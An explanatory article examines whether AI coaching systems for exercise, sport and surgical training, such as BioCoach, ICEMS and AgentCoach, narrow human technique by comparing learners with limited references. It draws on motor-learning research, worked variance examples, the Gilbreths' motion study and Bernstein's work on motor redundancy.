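# AI coaching of physical skills and the narrowing of technique

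## What would it mean for AI coaching to make technique more alike?

An AI coach is software that uses cameras, motion sensors or a simulator to judge how a person moves, then advises them on what to change. Developers have built such systems for gym exercise, ball sports, climbing, yoga and surgery. Most of these developers hope to ease a shortage of human coaches, who are expensive and can watch only a few learners at a time.

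*From 3D Pose to Prose* (Ji, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes BioCoach, a prototype for home exercise. When someone squats in front of its camera, the program estimates their joint angles from the video, selects the joints that matter for a squat and finds where each repetition begins and ends. It then aligns the repetition with a "curated reference trajectory", a stored record of how the joint angles should change during the exercise, and compares the two at key moments such as the deepest point. In the paper's example, the right knee bends to 85 degrees where the reference angle is 90, and a language model turns that difference into advice.

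Suppose a few million people learned to squat with a program of this kind. Those who naturally stop at 80 degrees would get advice to bend further, those who reach 100 would get advice to bend less, and after some months they might all squat more alike than they would have without it. Narrowing is this reduction in the differences between people's techniques for the same task. People who worry about it usually also worry that technique might drift towards qualities that are easy to measure, because software can easily measure speed, joint angles and economy of movement but can hardly measure the feel of a load.

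Human coaches also hand down their favourite techniques, but their opinions about the squat vary widely, while every copy of a coaching program contains the same stored version of it.

### Technique, feedback and learning

Technique is the way a person carries out a movement, as distinct from its result. Two basketball players may score equally often from the free-throw line with different techniques, one keeping the elbow tucked in and the other pointing it outwards.

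Learners get a good deal of information about a movement from their own eyes, muscles and joints. Augmented feedback is information from a coach or a device. Researchers call it knowledge of results when it concerns the outcome and knowledge of performance when it concerns the movement itself. *The Role of Augmented Feedback on Motor Learning* (Moinuddin, Goel and Sethi, 2021) illustrates the difference with a golf lesson. The instructor gives knowledge of results by telling a student that the shot went into the right rough, and knowledge of performance by pointing out a short backswing.

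This difference matters a great deal for narrowing. Golfers who learn only where the ball went still have to find a remedy, and they may find different ones, whereas golfers who are told about the backswing are given the remedy. AI coaches mostly give remedies. In *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books*, Rai and Kovashka (2026) class the comments that such systems generate as knowledge of performance, and divide them into descriptive comments, which report what the body did, and prescriptive comments, which name a correction.

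AI coaches can prescribe technique very exactly. BioCoach's developers started with exercise videos that came with remarks such as "lower your body more". According to Drexel University's *Getting an Exercise Form Coaching Assist From AI*, they replaced these with targets such as "increase elbow flexion to 90 degrees at the bottom". The new target allows only one of the many depths that would have satisfied the original remark.

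A correction may also disappear when the feedback stops. To check for learning, researchers use a retention test, in which learners repeat the practised task later without feedback, or a transfer test, in which they attempt a new or harder version of it. The review *Parameters and Measures in Assessment of Motor Learning in Neurorehabilitation* gives the example of trials that trained people in reaching movements and then tested them on drawing circles.

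Tacit skill is ability that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. For example, a potter may feel that a clay wall is about to collapse, and ease off, without being able to say how they knew.

### Two kinds of variation

"More alike" can mean that technique varies less from one person to another or less from one attempt to the next by the same person, and a careless study can confuse the two. Statisticians measure both kinds of variation as variances. The among-person variance is the mean squared distance of each learner's average from the average of the whole group. The within-person variance is the mean squared distance of each attempt from the average of the learner who made it. If all learners make the same number of attempts, the two add up to the total variance.

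This example uses invented numbers for how far ten learners bend the knee in a squat. At the start, two learners average 80 degrees, two average 85, and so on up to 100. Half of each learner's attempts are 6 degrees above their own average, and half are 6 degrees below. The table compares this starting point with two possible outcomes.

| | Learners' averages (two learners at each) | Among-person variance | Within-person variance | Total variance |
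|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80°, 85°, 90°, 95°, 100° | 50 | 36 | 86 |
| Every learner becomes steadier | 80°, 85°, 90°, 95°, 100° | 50 | 4 | 54 |
| Learners move towards 90° | 84°, 87°, 90°, 93°, 96° | 18 | 36 | 54 |

The total variance falls from 86 to 54 whether each learner becomes steadier or the learners' averages move closer together. Technique narrows only in the second case. In the first, each person's wobble drops from 6 degrees to 2, so ten people each squat more consistently, but their averages differ as much as before.

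A researcher who films each learner once cannot tell whether learners have become more alike or each has become steadier, because a single attempt reflects both a person's usual technique and their variation between attempts. Filming several attempts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the average of four attempts still carries a quarter of the within-person variance. If coaching makes people steadier, a study with few attempts per person will therefore overestimate how much their usual techniques converged.

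Beginners' errors often vary widely, and practice removes the worst of them, so learners may grow more alike with no coach at all. Suppose ten similar learners practise without the AI coach and their among-person variance falls from 50 to 32, while the coached group's falls from 50 to 18. The coach then accounts for a difference of 14, and practice for the rest of the fall. Narrowing through AI coaching therefore means a fall in among-person variation relative to comparable learners who had no AI coach. A change in the average does not count, because if all ten learners squatted 5 degrees deeper, they would still differ from one another as much as before.

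### Four links in the argument

AI coaching can make technique more alike across a whole population only if four conditions hold. First, the system measures only some qualities of a movement. Second, it compares learners with a limited reference, meaning the model, recording or set of expert data it uses as its standard. Third, learners bring their technique closer to that reference and keep the change. Fourth, enough people use similar systems for the effect to show beyond individual users. Each condition can be tested, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

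Selective measurement is the easiest to establish. *AIDE* (Ito, 2026) tests a coaching system of the same name on basketball and soccer. The system reduces the learner to 17 points on the body, each with a position and a velocity. The standard set of points stops at the wrists and ankles, so it omits the fingers that guide a basketball shot. The system gives advice under six headings: head, shoulder, hands, arms, legs and jump. Its advice about the hands must therefore be based on the movement of the points around them. Systems that work from the full video image take in more, but those that learn from experts' comments still miss tacit skill, which by definition those comments leave out. None of this proves that technique narrows. Learners may still differ in everything the system ignores, and the harm, if there is any, may be that those qualities are neglected.

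The limited reference is also well documented, at least in how these systems are designed. According to *ViSTAR* (2026), a paper on training with augmented reality, earlier systems for coaching sport generally "compare user motion to ideal models" and display the discrepancies. *A tiny smart patch could help you get your workout form right* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a wearable patch from IIT Gandhinagar that compares the wearer with expert athletes. When Ji and colleagues removed the BioCoach module that checks movement against the reference, a language model's rating of the system's biomechanical accuracy fell from 3.26 to 2.04 on a scale of 1 to 5. The result is a little circular, because the rating is higher when the advice agrees with comments that the developers had themselves rewritten around joint angles, but it still shows that much of BioCoach's advice comes from the comparison.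 BioCoach does supply its language model with the user's height, weight and girth, but its tolerances depend on the exercise rather than on these measurements.

An AI coach can rely on an expert reference that learners never see. Ito's system shows learners no expert and needs none once it is in use. During training, however, a first version of the model learned from the differences between learners' and experts' poses, and the final version keeps the part of that model that encodes movement. Pairing each learner with five different experts in the training data does little to guard against a single standard, because all five pairs carry the same coaching comment. The correction therefore does not depend on which expert the learner resembles.

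Disagreement among experts can disappear earlier, when developers prepare the training data. In *StreamCoach*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a live coach for basketball, soccer and bouldering (climbing on low walls without ropes) from 1,213 video sequences with expert commentary. They split the commentary into separate judgements and discarded those that conflicted about the same detail. This makes the training data cleaner, and some of the conflicts may be mistakes, but a conflict can also mean that two ways of moving both work. A system trained without these judgements may leave the contested details of a learner's technique alone, or it may apply to them what it learned from uncontested details.

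There is much less evidence on whether learners change and keep the change. Ji and colleagues scored BioCoach's comments on recorded videos but did not test whether anyone's squat improved. The broadest evidence from learners comes from *Effects of AI-based real-time feedback on students’ motor-skill performance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which pooled eleven studies of students taking physical education. After the intervention, students who received AI feedback outperformed those who did not by an average of 1.484 standard deviations, measured as Hedges' g. This advantage is very large but also very uncertain. The effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.036 to 4.003, and one handball study, in which fellow students passed on feedback from ChatGPT, reported an effect of 4.918. Without that study, the average drops to 1.175. He and colleagues rate the certainty of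 the evidence as very low.

Even a firm figure would not show whether technique became more alike, because the figures compare average scores, and an average can rise while the differences in technique shrink, grow or stay the same. Four of the eleven studies taught forms of yoga or Baduanjin, a Chinese routine of set exercises, where teachers already want everyone to make the same movement. None of the pooled outcomes came from a delayed retention test or a transfer test, so the students may have lost the improvement as soon as the feedback stopped. He and colleagues left out surgical training, in which other researchers have run controlled trials of AI tutors.

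The last condition concerns reach, and here the argument is still mostly a forecast. Apple (2026) announced a redesigned Health app in September. MacTech (2026) describes the app's home assessments of flexibility, strength, balance and movement mechanics, which use the iPhone's camera and give audio and visual feedback as the person moves. These assessments do not teach a skill, and Apple withdrew the app in October. *Apple's redesigned Health app returns in iOS 27.3 beta* (Mangalam, 2026) reported on 3 November that it was back in a developer beta. Even so, a feature of this sort would put one set of criteria on a great many phones.

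Different products may also rely on the same data. Liang and colleagues in China, Ito at Hitachi in Tokyo, and Rai and Kovashka in Pittsburgh all drew on Ego-Exo4D, a collection of videos of skilled and amateur performers with commentary by expert coaches. Rai and Kovashka point out that this expert feedback covers only three sports, and that the soccer and basketball videos show shooting and dribbling drills, not the full range of play. If commercial coaches are built from the same few collections, people who use different apps may still be coached toward much the same technique.

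If the references do differ, the population can become more varied even as each app's users become more alike. For example, if one app moved five of the ten learners to 80 degrees and a rival moved the other five to 100, everyone within each group would squat to the same angle, but the among-person variance across all ten would double from 50 to 100.

### When narrowing is welcome

Some techniques cause injuries, and it would be good if they disappeared. Drexel University presents BioCoach as a way to prevent injuries among people who exercise at home without a trainer, and cites a 48% rise in injuries from home exercise during the Covid-19 pandemic. Jump landings are a clearer case, because a poor landing can tear a ligament in the knee. Moinuddin and colleagues describe a review of 18 studies in which feedback changed how much the knee, hip and trunk bent and reduced the force of impact.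 If every athlete stopped landing on stiff legs, among-person variation would fall and nothing worth keeping would be lost.

Losing a technique matters when it was a workable alternative. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their references "may miss exercise variants and adaptive forms". A person with a stiff ankle or an artificial leg may have found a safe way to squat that looks like an error compared with the stored reference. Short and tall climbers often need different moves on the same wall, and a coach that favours the tall climber's solution does not help the short one. Variance falls whether people stop using a dangerous landing or a useful climbing move, so researchers who want to know whether narrowing does harm must also record how well each technique works, for whom, and how often it causes injury.

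## How does an AI coach decide that a movement is wrong?

Like BioCoach, many AI coaches estimate where the body or a tool was at each moment, reduce those positions to a few measurements, compare the measurements with a reference, and choose what to tell the learner. A good technique can look like an error at any of these steps.

### From the sensor to the body

Many AI coaches for sport use a single camera, because nearly everyone owns one. CoachMe, a system for figure skating and boxing (Yeh, Su and colleagues, 2025), passes each video to a pose estimator, a neural network that estimates the positions of 22 joints in three dimensions. On three standard test datasets, the estimator's average error per joint ranges from 47 to 91 millimetres. An error of 5 centimetres at the knee can change the estimated angle of a 40-centimetre thigh by about 7 degrees. The estimates for neighbouring joints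 are often off in the same direction, which makes the error in the angle smaller. Even so, a coach that corrects a difference of 5 degrees, as BioCoach does in its developers' example, may sometimes be correcting the estimator's mistake rather than the learner's.

The estimates also jitter from one frame to the next. Yeh and colleagues ran two pose estimators on the same skating videos, and the joints appeared to move about five times as far between frames with the rougher one. A measure of how far a hand travels adds up these small shifts, so changing the software could make the same skater look much less efficient. Developers can filter out much of the jitter, but this also blurs quick movements.

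Some differences between people are easy to remove at this stage. *PoseForge* (Dash and Narechania, 2026) describes a tool for analysing how cricketers bat. The tool measures every position from the batter's pelvis and relabels the left and right limbs as leading and trailing, so that the software treats left-handed and right-handed batters alike. The developers could keep handedness from counting as an error only because they knew about it in advance.

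Inertial sensors, which people wear on the body or attach to a racket, work without a camera. They measure acceleration and rotation, but not position. To estimate position, software has to add up acceleration over time to get velocity, then add up velocity. A constant error in the measured acceleration therefore causes a position error that grows with the square of the time. An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the estimated position half a metre off after ten seconds. Developers who use these sensors therefore tend to rely on rotation, timing and smoothness instead.

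A surgical simulator needs much less guesswork, because the learner holds the handles of a machine that records its own movements. Fifty times a second, the NeuroVR, a virtual-reality simulator for brain surgery, records the movement and force of two instruments, the bleeding and the tissue that the learner removes. In the training exercises discussed below, surgeons cannot choose their instruments, angle of view or power setting, so the exercises remove any differences of technique in those respects before anything is measured.

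### Why the measurements favour economy

A list of joint positions is hard to judge, so developers reduce it to features, which are single numbers that are easy to interpret. The table shows the most common features.

| Feature | How software calculates it | What usually earns a better score |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Time from the start of the movement to the end | Less time |
| Path length | Sum of the distances that a hand or tool travels between recordings | A shorter path |
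| Smoothness | Often from jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes | Less jerk |
| Force | Average or highest force on the tissue or object | Less force, if the material is delicate |
| Joint angle | Angle between two neighbouring parts of a limb | An angle closer to the target |
| Symmetry | Difference between the left and right sides | A smaller difference |

Measures of duration, path length, smoothness and force all reward economy of movement. This makes sense partly because beginners hesitate, overshoot and correct themselves, which adds time, distance and jerk. Economy is also easy to score. A program can tell that one path is shorter than another without information about the movement's purpose, but it can't score a joint angle until somebody supplies a target.

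But the most economical movement is not always the best one. A surgeon may slow down near a blood vessel, or take a longer route to get a better view. The appendix of *ViSTAR* lists a real coach's comments on basketball moves. One recommends changing from a smooth motion to "a more rhythmic movement", and another suggests a fake with the eyes. A smoothness score might well be lower for the rhythmic version, and a skeleton of joints would not include the eyes.

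Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Experts are often quick because they see early what needs doing, so speed is a fair sign of skill among people who aren't being timed. Once a coach rewards speed, a learner can get faster just by hurrying, and speed no longer shows whether they have an expert's judgement.

Developers can reduce this problem by measuring several things that are hard to improve at the same time. The Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS) is an AI tutor that researchers at McGill University in Montreal built for the NeuroVR. *Continuous monitoring of surgical bimanual expertise using deep neural networks* (Yilmaz, Winkler-Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) describes its sixteen measures, which cover safety, quality, efficiency, movement and the coordination of both hands. A student who rushes and causes bleeding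 therefore loses on one measure what they gain on another.

It is less clear how well the combined score measures the quality of surgery. In *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2024) compared the score with ratings from two experts who did not know how each student had trained. The rank correlation was 0.224, where 1 would mean that the score and the ratings put students in the same order. The two experts agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.258, so the low correlation may reflect problems with the ratings as much as with the score.

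Joint angles let an AI coach judge the movement as well as its result. A batter can hit an excellent shot with a posture that strains the body, and Dash and Narechania argue that such habits can add up to stress injuries. But somebody then has to separate faults from style. The eleven cricket experts they interviewed regarded balance, a steady head and joint alignment as fundamentals, and treated other aspects of technique as personal. "You cannot tell an unorthodox player to bat like Virat Kohli", one coach told them, referring to the Indian star. Whether an AI coach would try to do that depends largely on the reference it compares players with.

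### A single recorded model

The simplest reference is a recording of one person doing the movement well. For CoachMe, Yeh and colleagues took references from YouTube coaching videos that a professional coach had approved. The system aligns the learner's video with the reference where they match best, then subtracts an encoded version of the learner's movement from an encoded version of the reference movement. A separate network can pick out the stretch that most probably needs correcting, and its choice matches a coach's labels about 76% of the time. A small language model writes the comment based on the learner's movement and its difference from the reference.

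Every learner differs from the recording in some way, and CoachMe learns from coaches' comments which differences to mention instead of applying a fixed tolerance. Its training videos show novices. A single coach annotated all the skating jumps, and the boxing data consist of ten beginners throwing two kinds of punch. The data therefore contain many examples of faults but few of harmless differences. The system could leave room for a second good technique if the data included skilled athletes who moved differently from the recording and whose coaches approved.

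Yeh and colleagues used a single coaching style because the athletes they interviewed preferred a consistent coach to a mixture of styles. They suggest that developers could build other virtual coaches from other people's comments. A learner with an unusual technique would then need to find the right virtual coach, as they would with human coaches.

It is less clear how strongly the recording shapes the advice. A language model rated how well CoachMe's boxing advice matched the coaches' on a scale of 1 to 5. The rating rose from 1.85 to 2.20 when CoachMe compared whole movements with the reference, but was only 1.61 when the system first picked out the faulty stretch. Human evaluators rated 56% of the boxing comments and 27% of the skating comments as good. If the mistakes in poor advice are scattered, the advice will not do much to draw learners towards one technique, though it may do other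 harm.

### A band around expert values

ICEMS uses an error band, a range around the reference value within which a movement counts as correct. To build the system, Yilmaz and colleagues recorded 14 neurosurgeons and 12 medical students, who each removed simulated brain tumours six times. They trained a network to distinguish the two groups by scoring expertise every 0.2 seconds, on a scale from −1 for a novice to 1 for an expert. Other networks work in reverse, using the current state of the operation and an expertise score of 1 to predict how much force an expert would use at that moment, or how far apart the expert would hold the two instruments.

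The reference is therefore a running prediction rather than a fixed number. It still resembles an average, because a network trained in the usual way, by minimising squared error, tends to predict the average of what the experts did in similar circumstances.

During practice, ICEMS registers an error when the learner's performance differs from the predicted expert level by more than one standard deviation for at least one second. It applies this rule to five measures: the risk of bleeding, the risk of injuring healthy tissue, the force of the aspirator (which sucks the tumour away), the force of the bipolar forceps (which lift tissue and seal blood vessels), and the distance between the tips of the two instruments.

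A surgeon with an unusual but sound technique might do well or badly under this system. If the other measures reveal the surgeon's style, the prediction can shift to suit it, which a fixed average could not do. But Yilmaz and colleagues trained the network on what separates neurosurgeons from students, so a habit that a few neurosurgeons share with students will tend to lower the score, whether or not it does any harm. The neurosurgeons themselves averaged only 0.509, about halfway between the middle of the scale and the top. They also all came from one university, where they may well have picked up similar habits from one another.

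### Two good styles in one band

This example uses invented numbers and a much simpler band than the one in ICEMS. Suppose experts perform a task in one of two styles. A measure of their technique, such as how far the elbow points in or out, is normally distributed within each style, with a mean of +2 in one, a mean of −2 in the other, and a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. A developer who does not know about the two styles pools all the recordings and accepts any value within one standard deviation of the pooled mean.

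If a share *p* of the recordings comes from the +2 style, the pooled mean is 4*p* − 2 and the pooled variance is 0.25 + 16*p*(1 − *p*). The 0.25 is the variance within each style, and the rest comes from the gap between the two styles. With equal numbers of recordings from each style, the variance is 4.25 and the standard deviation is about 2.06.

| Experts in the data | Pooled mean | Accepted band | +2 movements that fail | −2 movements that fail |
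|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half use each style | 0 | −2.06 to 2.06 | 45% | 45% |
| 80% use +2 and 20% use −2 | 1.2 | −0.48 to 2.88 | 4% | Nearly all |
| All use +2 | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 32% | All |

With equal numbers in each group, a learner whose value is 0 passes, although no expert moves like that, and about 45% of expert movements fail. With the 80/20 mix, almost all of the majority's movements pass and almost all of the minority's fail. The overall failure rate for experts falls to 23%, so a developer who checked only that figure would conclude that the band had improved. In a group of 14 surgeons, a 20% minority would be about three people.

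The band also affects how much learners differ from one another. Suppose learners start with the same two styles as the experts, in the same proportions, and each one who fails changes their technique just enough to pass. If the two styles are equally common, the variance among learners falls from 4.25 to about 3.45, and both styles remain. With the 80/20 mix, it falls from 2.81 to about 1.16, because nearly everyone in the minority ends up at the lower edge of the band, at a value that hardly any expert uses. Real learners would have to change more, because their attempts vary and anyone who aimed exactly at the edge would fail about half the time.

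The more measures an AI coach checks, the more people's movements it marks as wrong. If it checked five independent, normally distributed measures and accepted values within one standard deviation of the expert mean, an expert movement would have a 68% chance of passing each one but only about a 15% chance of passing all five. Measures of the same movement are rarely independent, which usually makes the chance of passing all five higher.

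ICEMS excludes less than this because most of its rules are one-sided. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance*, by Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues, lists its six spoken instructions. Only the force of the bipolar forceps has an instruction in each direction. The other four are to reduce damage to healthy brain, bleeding, the distance between the instruments and the force of the aspirator. With four one-sided bands and one two-sided band, the chance of passing all five would be about 34%. Departures that last less than a second also pass. The band may also be wider than the spread among neurosurgeons, if its standard deviation comes from the training data, which included students as well. A direct test would be to let the tutor monitor experienced surgeons and count how often it interrupts them.

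One-sided rules also have a drawback, because they push everyone who fails in the same direction. In the half-and-half illustration, a rule against only high values would fail 45% of the +2 movements and none of the −2 movements. ICEMS nearly always pushes students towards economy. In the study by Davidovic and colleagues, the students it taught heard an average of about 12 instructions per five-minute exercise, mostly about using too much force. Pushing students to use less force on brain tissue is probably right, but it is less obvious that instruments should always be closer together.

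### Rules taken from a tutorial

*AgentCoach* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes its standard from any suitable tutorial video the learner uploads. A language model extracts the coaching points, such as "Stance slightly wider than shoulder-width" for a squat. It then turns each point into a measurement (a joint angle, the direction of a limb, a distance or a ratio of two distances) and specifies when to take it. The stance measurement is the distance between the ankles divided by the distance between the shoulders at the start of the squat.

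As with BioCoach's targets, an exact number then replaces the instructor's words. AgentCoach gets this number by measuring the instructor during one repetition. In the paper's example, the instructor's ratio of foot spacing to shoulder width is 1.3. AgentCoach accepts deviations of 15 degrees for angles and 10% for distances. If the 10% also applies to ratios, learners must place their feet between 1.17 and 1.43 shoulder widths apart. When an instructor recommends a knee angle of 90 degrees but bends to 97, the target becomes 97. A ratio does adjust to the size of the learner's body, unlike a distance in centimetres.

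AgentCoach leaves more freedom than this precision suggests, because it checks only what the tutorial mentions. Learners can do everything else their own way, delete a coaching point that does not suit them, or upload a video by an instructor who moves differently. The tolerances are also fairly generous. When Ma and colleagues tested the system, 24 adults passed roughly 85% of the checks on their first attempt at a skill and about 95% after ten attempts with the full system. Most of the checks therefore never required them to change anything.

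The rules also leave out anything that body positions cannot show. While developing the system, Ma and colleagues went through 55 tutorials and discarded the points about muscle activation, breathing, weight distribution or objects outside the body, which left 212 points. For example, the rules can cover a tennis coach's advice to bend the knees but not advice about the angle of the racket. A learner who follows the feedback closely may therefore attend to only part of the lesson, although they can still watch the original video.

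If a second good technique breaks one of the remaining rules by 20 degrees, AgentCoach marks it wrong every time until the learner deletes the rule, which a beginner is unlikely to know to do. AgentCoach also uses the same tolerances for everyone, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that human coaches are more flexible. For example, yoga teachers relax their standards for beginners and older people, and table tennis coaches tighten theirs as players improve.

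### Models trained on expert comments or expert movement

Some AI coaches have no explicit standard for correct movement. Ito's AI coach for basketball and soccer, AIDE, learned from expert coaches' spoken comments on videos of learners. Software transcribed the comments, and a language model condensed each one into a single sentence, a list of the body parts that needed improvement and a list of those that did well. AIDE was trained to produce similar output from the learner's movement. In effect, it treats a movement as wrong if it resembles those the coaches criticised.

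In principle, this approach can accommodate a second good technique better than a band can. If the coaches praised both the +2 style and the −2 style, a model with enough examples could learn to accept both and still criticise the awkward value in between. But the basketball data contain only 1,474 separate learner videos and the soccer data only 59, so a style used by 2% of players would appear in about 30 basketball videos and one soccer video. AIDE also named exactly the right set of body parts for improvement in only 15.8% of basketball videos, compared with 12.3% for a version never given an expert's movements. Ito evaluated its advice with automatic scores and language models, and leaves evaluation by human coaches to future work.

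In *ExpertEdit*, Somayazulu and Grauman (2026) trained their system on expert movement alone, without comments. The system redraws part of a novice's movement as an expert might have performed it, so the novice can watch an improved version of themselves. They trained a separate model for each of eight techniques, including a reverse layup in basketball, a penalty kick and several karate kicks.

Each model first translates expert movements into sequences of standard elements, like the words in a sentence. The developers then hide a stretch of the sequence around the key moment, up to 30% of the whole, and train the model to fill the gap from what comes before and after. They locate the key moment with a simple measurement, such as the highest upward speed in a layup or the greatest acceleration of the foot in a kick. When a novice uses the system, it replaces the same stretch of their movement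 with expert poses. It keeps the novice's timing, path through space and facing direction, and leaves the other poses largely unchanged.

This design avoids the false average in the illustration because the model chooses among standard elements, so it can propose +2 or −2 without proposing 0. It also uses the novice's own movement on either side of the gap, so it can suggest different corrections to different people. But the majority style still has an advantage. If the surrounding movement doesn't indicate a style and 80% of the experts used +2, the model is most likely to fill the gap with +2, even for a novice whose body is better suited to −2.

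ExpertEdit also doesn't check whether a movement is wrong. It redraws the key moment of every movement it receives, so it edits a sound but unusual takeoff just as it would a clumsy one. Its changes are small, though. In basketball and soccer, the edited poses came only 5 to 6% closer to those of comparable experts. Somayazulu and Grauman compared each edit with three experts to allow for differences between them, but a good edit that resembled none of the three would still have scored badly. They also asked people with experience of the two sports which edits would help them improve their form. In 112 comparisons with a rival system, these players preferred ExpertEdit 44% of the time and the rival 26%, and chose neither in the rest.

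### Choosing what to say

A comparison usually finds several differences at once, and a learner cannot attend to all of them. ICEMS therefore ranks errors in a fixed order: injury to healthy tissue, bleeding, the distance between the instruments, the force of the forceps and the force of the aspirator. If several errors occur together, the learner hears only about the highest-ranked one. The order puts safety ahead of efficiency, but in practice students heard far more about force because they made those errors more often.

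AgentCoach takes the learner's recent attempts into account. Ma and colleagues interviewed coaches and trainees, who described dealing with one point at a time and starting with the basics, so the system chooses one of six responses. It corrects a new error, explains a recurring one, praises an improvement, confirms that a movement is still right, gives a short reminder when an old error returns, or stays silent.

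These choices affect how closely a learner has to match the reference. A coach that reports every deviation requires the learner to copy the reference, while one that reports only the largest allows smaller differences. The comments in *ViSTAR* show how much the two approaches can differ. A basic automatic system told one player that the left elbow and knee were moving too far to the side and that the right knee and ankle were moving too much. The human coach's comments mention posture and rhythm, but all five also include the advice to look up, which a player can follow with the knees and elbows in many positions.

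## Is there one best technique for a physical task?

Comparing everyone with the same reference would do little harm if each task had one technique that was best for everybody. Frank Gilbreth, an American building contractor, and Lillian Gilbreth, a psychologist, spent much of the early twentieth century looking for what they called the "one best way" to do a task.

### What the Gilbreths changed

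Frank Gilbreth started asking whether a task has one best technique while he was learning to lay bricks. The bricklayer who taught him used one set of motions to work quickly, another to work slowly, and a third to show apprentices what to do. The instructors in AgentCoach's tutorial videos may also move differently when they demonstrate. Gilbreth divided bricklaying into separate motions, removed those he thought unnecessary, and cut the number per brick from eighteen to five, and in one case to two.

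Gilbreth did much of this by changing the materials and the workplace. Bricklayers used to tap each brick down into the mortar. He had his workers mix the mortar to a consistency that let a bricklayer press the brick to the right depth by hand instead. An adjustable scaffold kept the bricks within easy reach, so the bricklayer didn't have to stoop for each one. An AI coach that watched only the bricklayer's body might have recommended a quicker tap, but it could not have suggested changing the mortar.

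The Gilbreths later filmed workers next to a clock. They also attached small lights to workers' hands and arms and photographed them with the shutter open, so that each movement left a bright line on the picture. They used these lines to build three-dimensional models of the movement. In *Motion Models*, Gilbreth and Gilbreth (1915) presented the models as both measuring devices and a way to pass on experience to learners. Such a model served much the same purpose as the stored squat in BioCoach.

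In *Applied Motion Study*, the Gilbreths describe the best way as a combination of elements from several skilled operators' methods, rather than a copy of the best worker's. This assumes that the elements still work when combined. One bricklayer's quick way of spreading mortar may depend on where they stand, and may be slower for a colleague who stands somewhere else.

Trade unions opposed scientific management, the movement that included motion study. Price's *One best way* describes fierce resistance from the American Federation of Labor as managers took control of how people worked. One reason, according to History Matters, was that once managers had divided a skilled job into simple tasks, they could give each task to a worker who was easy to replace. Gilbreth (1911), in *Motion Study*, answered that "all operations requiring skill" would stay with the bricklayer, who would have more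 time for the "art" in the work.

This argument was mostly about power and pay, and it did not settle whether the same five motions suited tall and short bricklayers equally well. The reduction from eighteen motions per brick to five is good evidence that many bricklayers were wasting effort, but a method can use fewer motions than the old one without being the best for each person who uses it. The Gilbreths also had a business to promote. Price (1989), in *Frank and Lillian Gilbreth and the Manufacture and Marketing of Motion Study*, writes that nobody worked harder to popularise such methods.

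### Different movements, same result

Nikolai Bernstein, a Soviet physiologist, recorded skilled workers too, but he noticed how much their movements varied. *Analysis of Accuracy in Pointing with Redundant Hand-held Tools* summarises his best-known observation, that when professional blacksmiths struck a chisel repeatedly, the path of the hammer's tip varied less than the paths of the joints in the arm that held it. If each joint had varied independently, the deviations would have added up along the arm and the tip would have varied most. The joints must therefore have compensated for one another. For example, the wrist might have corrected for an elbow that was slightly too far out.

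They can do this because of motor redundancy, which means that many different movements can achieve the same result. *Learning and transfer of complex motor skills in virtual reality* gives the example of pointing. The arm can rotate in seven independent ways, not counting the hand, but three numbers are enough to specify where the fingertip should be. A person can therefore keep a fingertip on one spot while swinging the elbow up and down. Some tasks also allow more than one result, such as touching any point along a line.

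Bernstein observed that a skilled blacksmith's own movements vary, so a learner has no single fixed movement to copy. But two blacksmiths could each vary in this way and still have the same technique on average.

Famié and Amorim (2026), in *Different spatio-temporal strategies for controlling a striking gesture to slide an object*, asked 33 adults to hit a small cube with the index finger so that it slid 25 or 50 centimetres and stopped at a mark. The surface and its slope also varied, so the starting speed the cube needed ranged from 0.97 to 2.50 metres per second. Participants had to keep the elbow in place but could otherwise strike as they liked, and each made 120 attempts. They differed in technique and fell into three groups. One group kept the duration of the strike roughly constant and hit harder by moving the finger further, while the other two also changed the duration, in different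 ways.

The three groups were about equally accurate. This is direct evidence that people can settle on different techniques that work about as well, although 33 people are too few to rule out a modest difference in accuracy. But whichever technique people used, they had to get the speed at impact right. The same seems to hold for crafts, where potters can make nearly identical pots with different hand movements.

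Skill may even bring more variation in the joints. *Forward to Bernstein* (Biryukova and Sirotkina, 2020) describes recordings of stone knappers, who shape stone by striking it with a hammer. The best experts used the widest variety of joint movements, and the beginners used the narrowest. Yet the experts also had the least joint movement that contributed nothing to the hammer's motion. Each skill level included strokes by several people, so the result mixes variation within each person's strokes with differences between people. Either way, a coaching program that rewarded consistent joint angles could easily rate the beginners above the experts.

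### Why an average can be wrong

Suppose someone throws a ball from ground level at 10 metres per second, and it has to land 10 metres away on level ground. If air resistance is negligible, the ball travels a distance of *v*² sin(2*θ*) / *g*, where *v* is the speed, *θ* is the release angle and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared). This distance is 10 metres when sin(2*θ*) is 0.981, so two release angles work, about 39.4 and 50.6 degrees. Their average is 45 degrees.

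| Release angle | Distance | Highest point | Time in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.4° | 10.00 m | 2.05 m | 1.29 s |
| 45° | 10.19 m | 2.55 m | 1.44 s |
| 50.6° | 10.00 m | 3.04 m | 1.58 s |

Half of a group of perfect throwers might use the low throw and half the high one. A developer who averaged their release angles would tell learners to throw at 45 degrees, and anyone who did so at the same speed would overshoot by about 19 centimetres. The error grows as the two correct angles move apart. At 12 metres per second they are about 21.5 and 68.5 degrees, and a throw at their average, which is still 45 degrees, lands 4.7 metres too far.

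Sports scientists have built references this way, by averaging the movements of many athletes into a "standard motion". In *Challenging Conventional Paradigms in Applied Sports Biomechanics Research*, Glazier and Mehdizadeh (2018) object that this treats every difference between athletes as error. An average is a reasonable guide when good performers cluster around one technique, so a developer needs to check whether they do. Bernstein thought they often did not. Biryukova and Sirotkina report that he saw movements such as hammering and running as falling into a few distinct styles with nothing in between.

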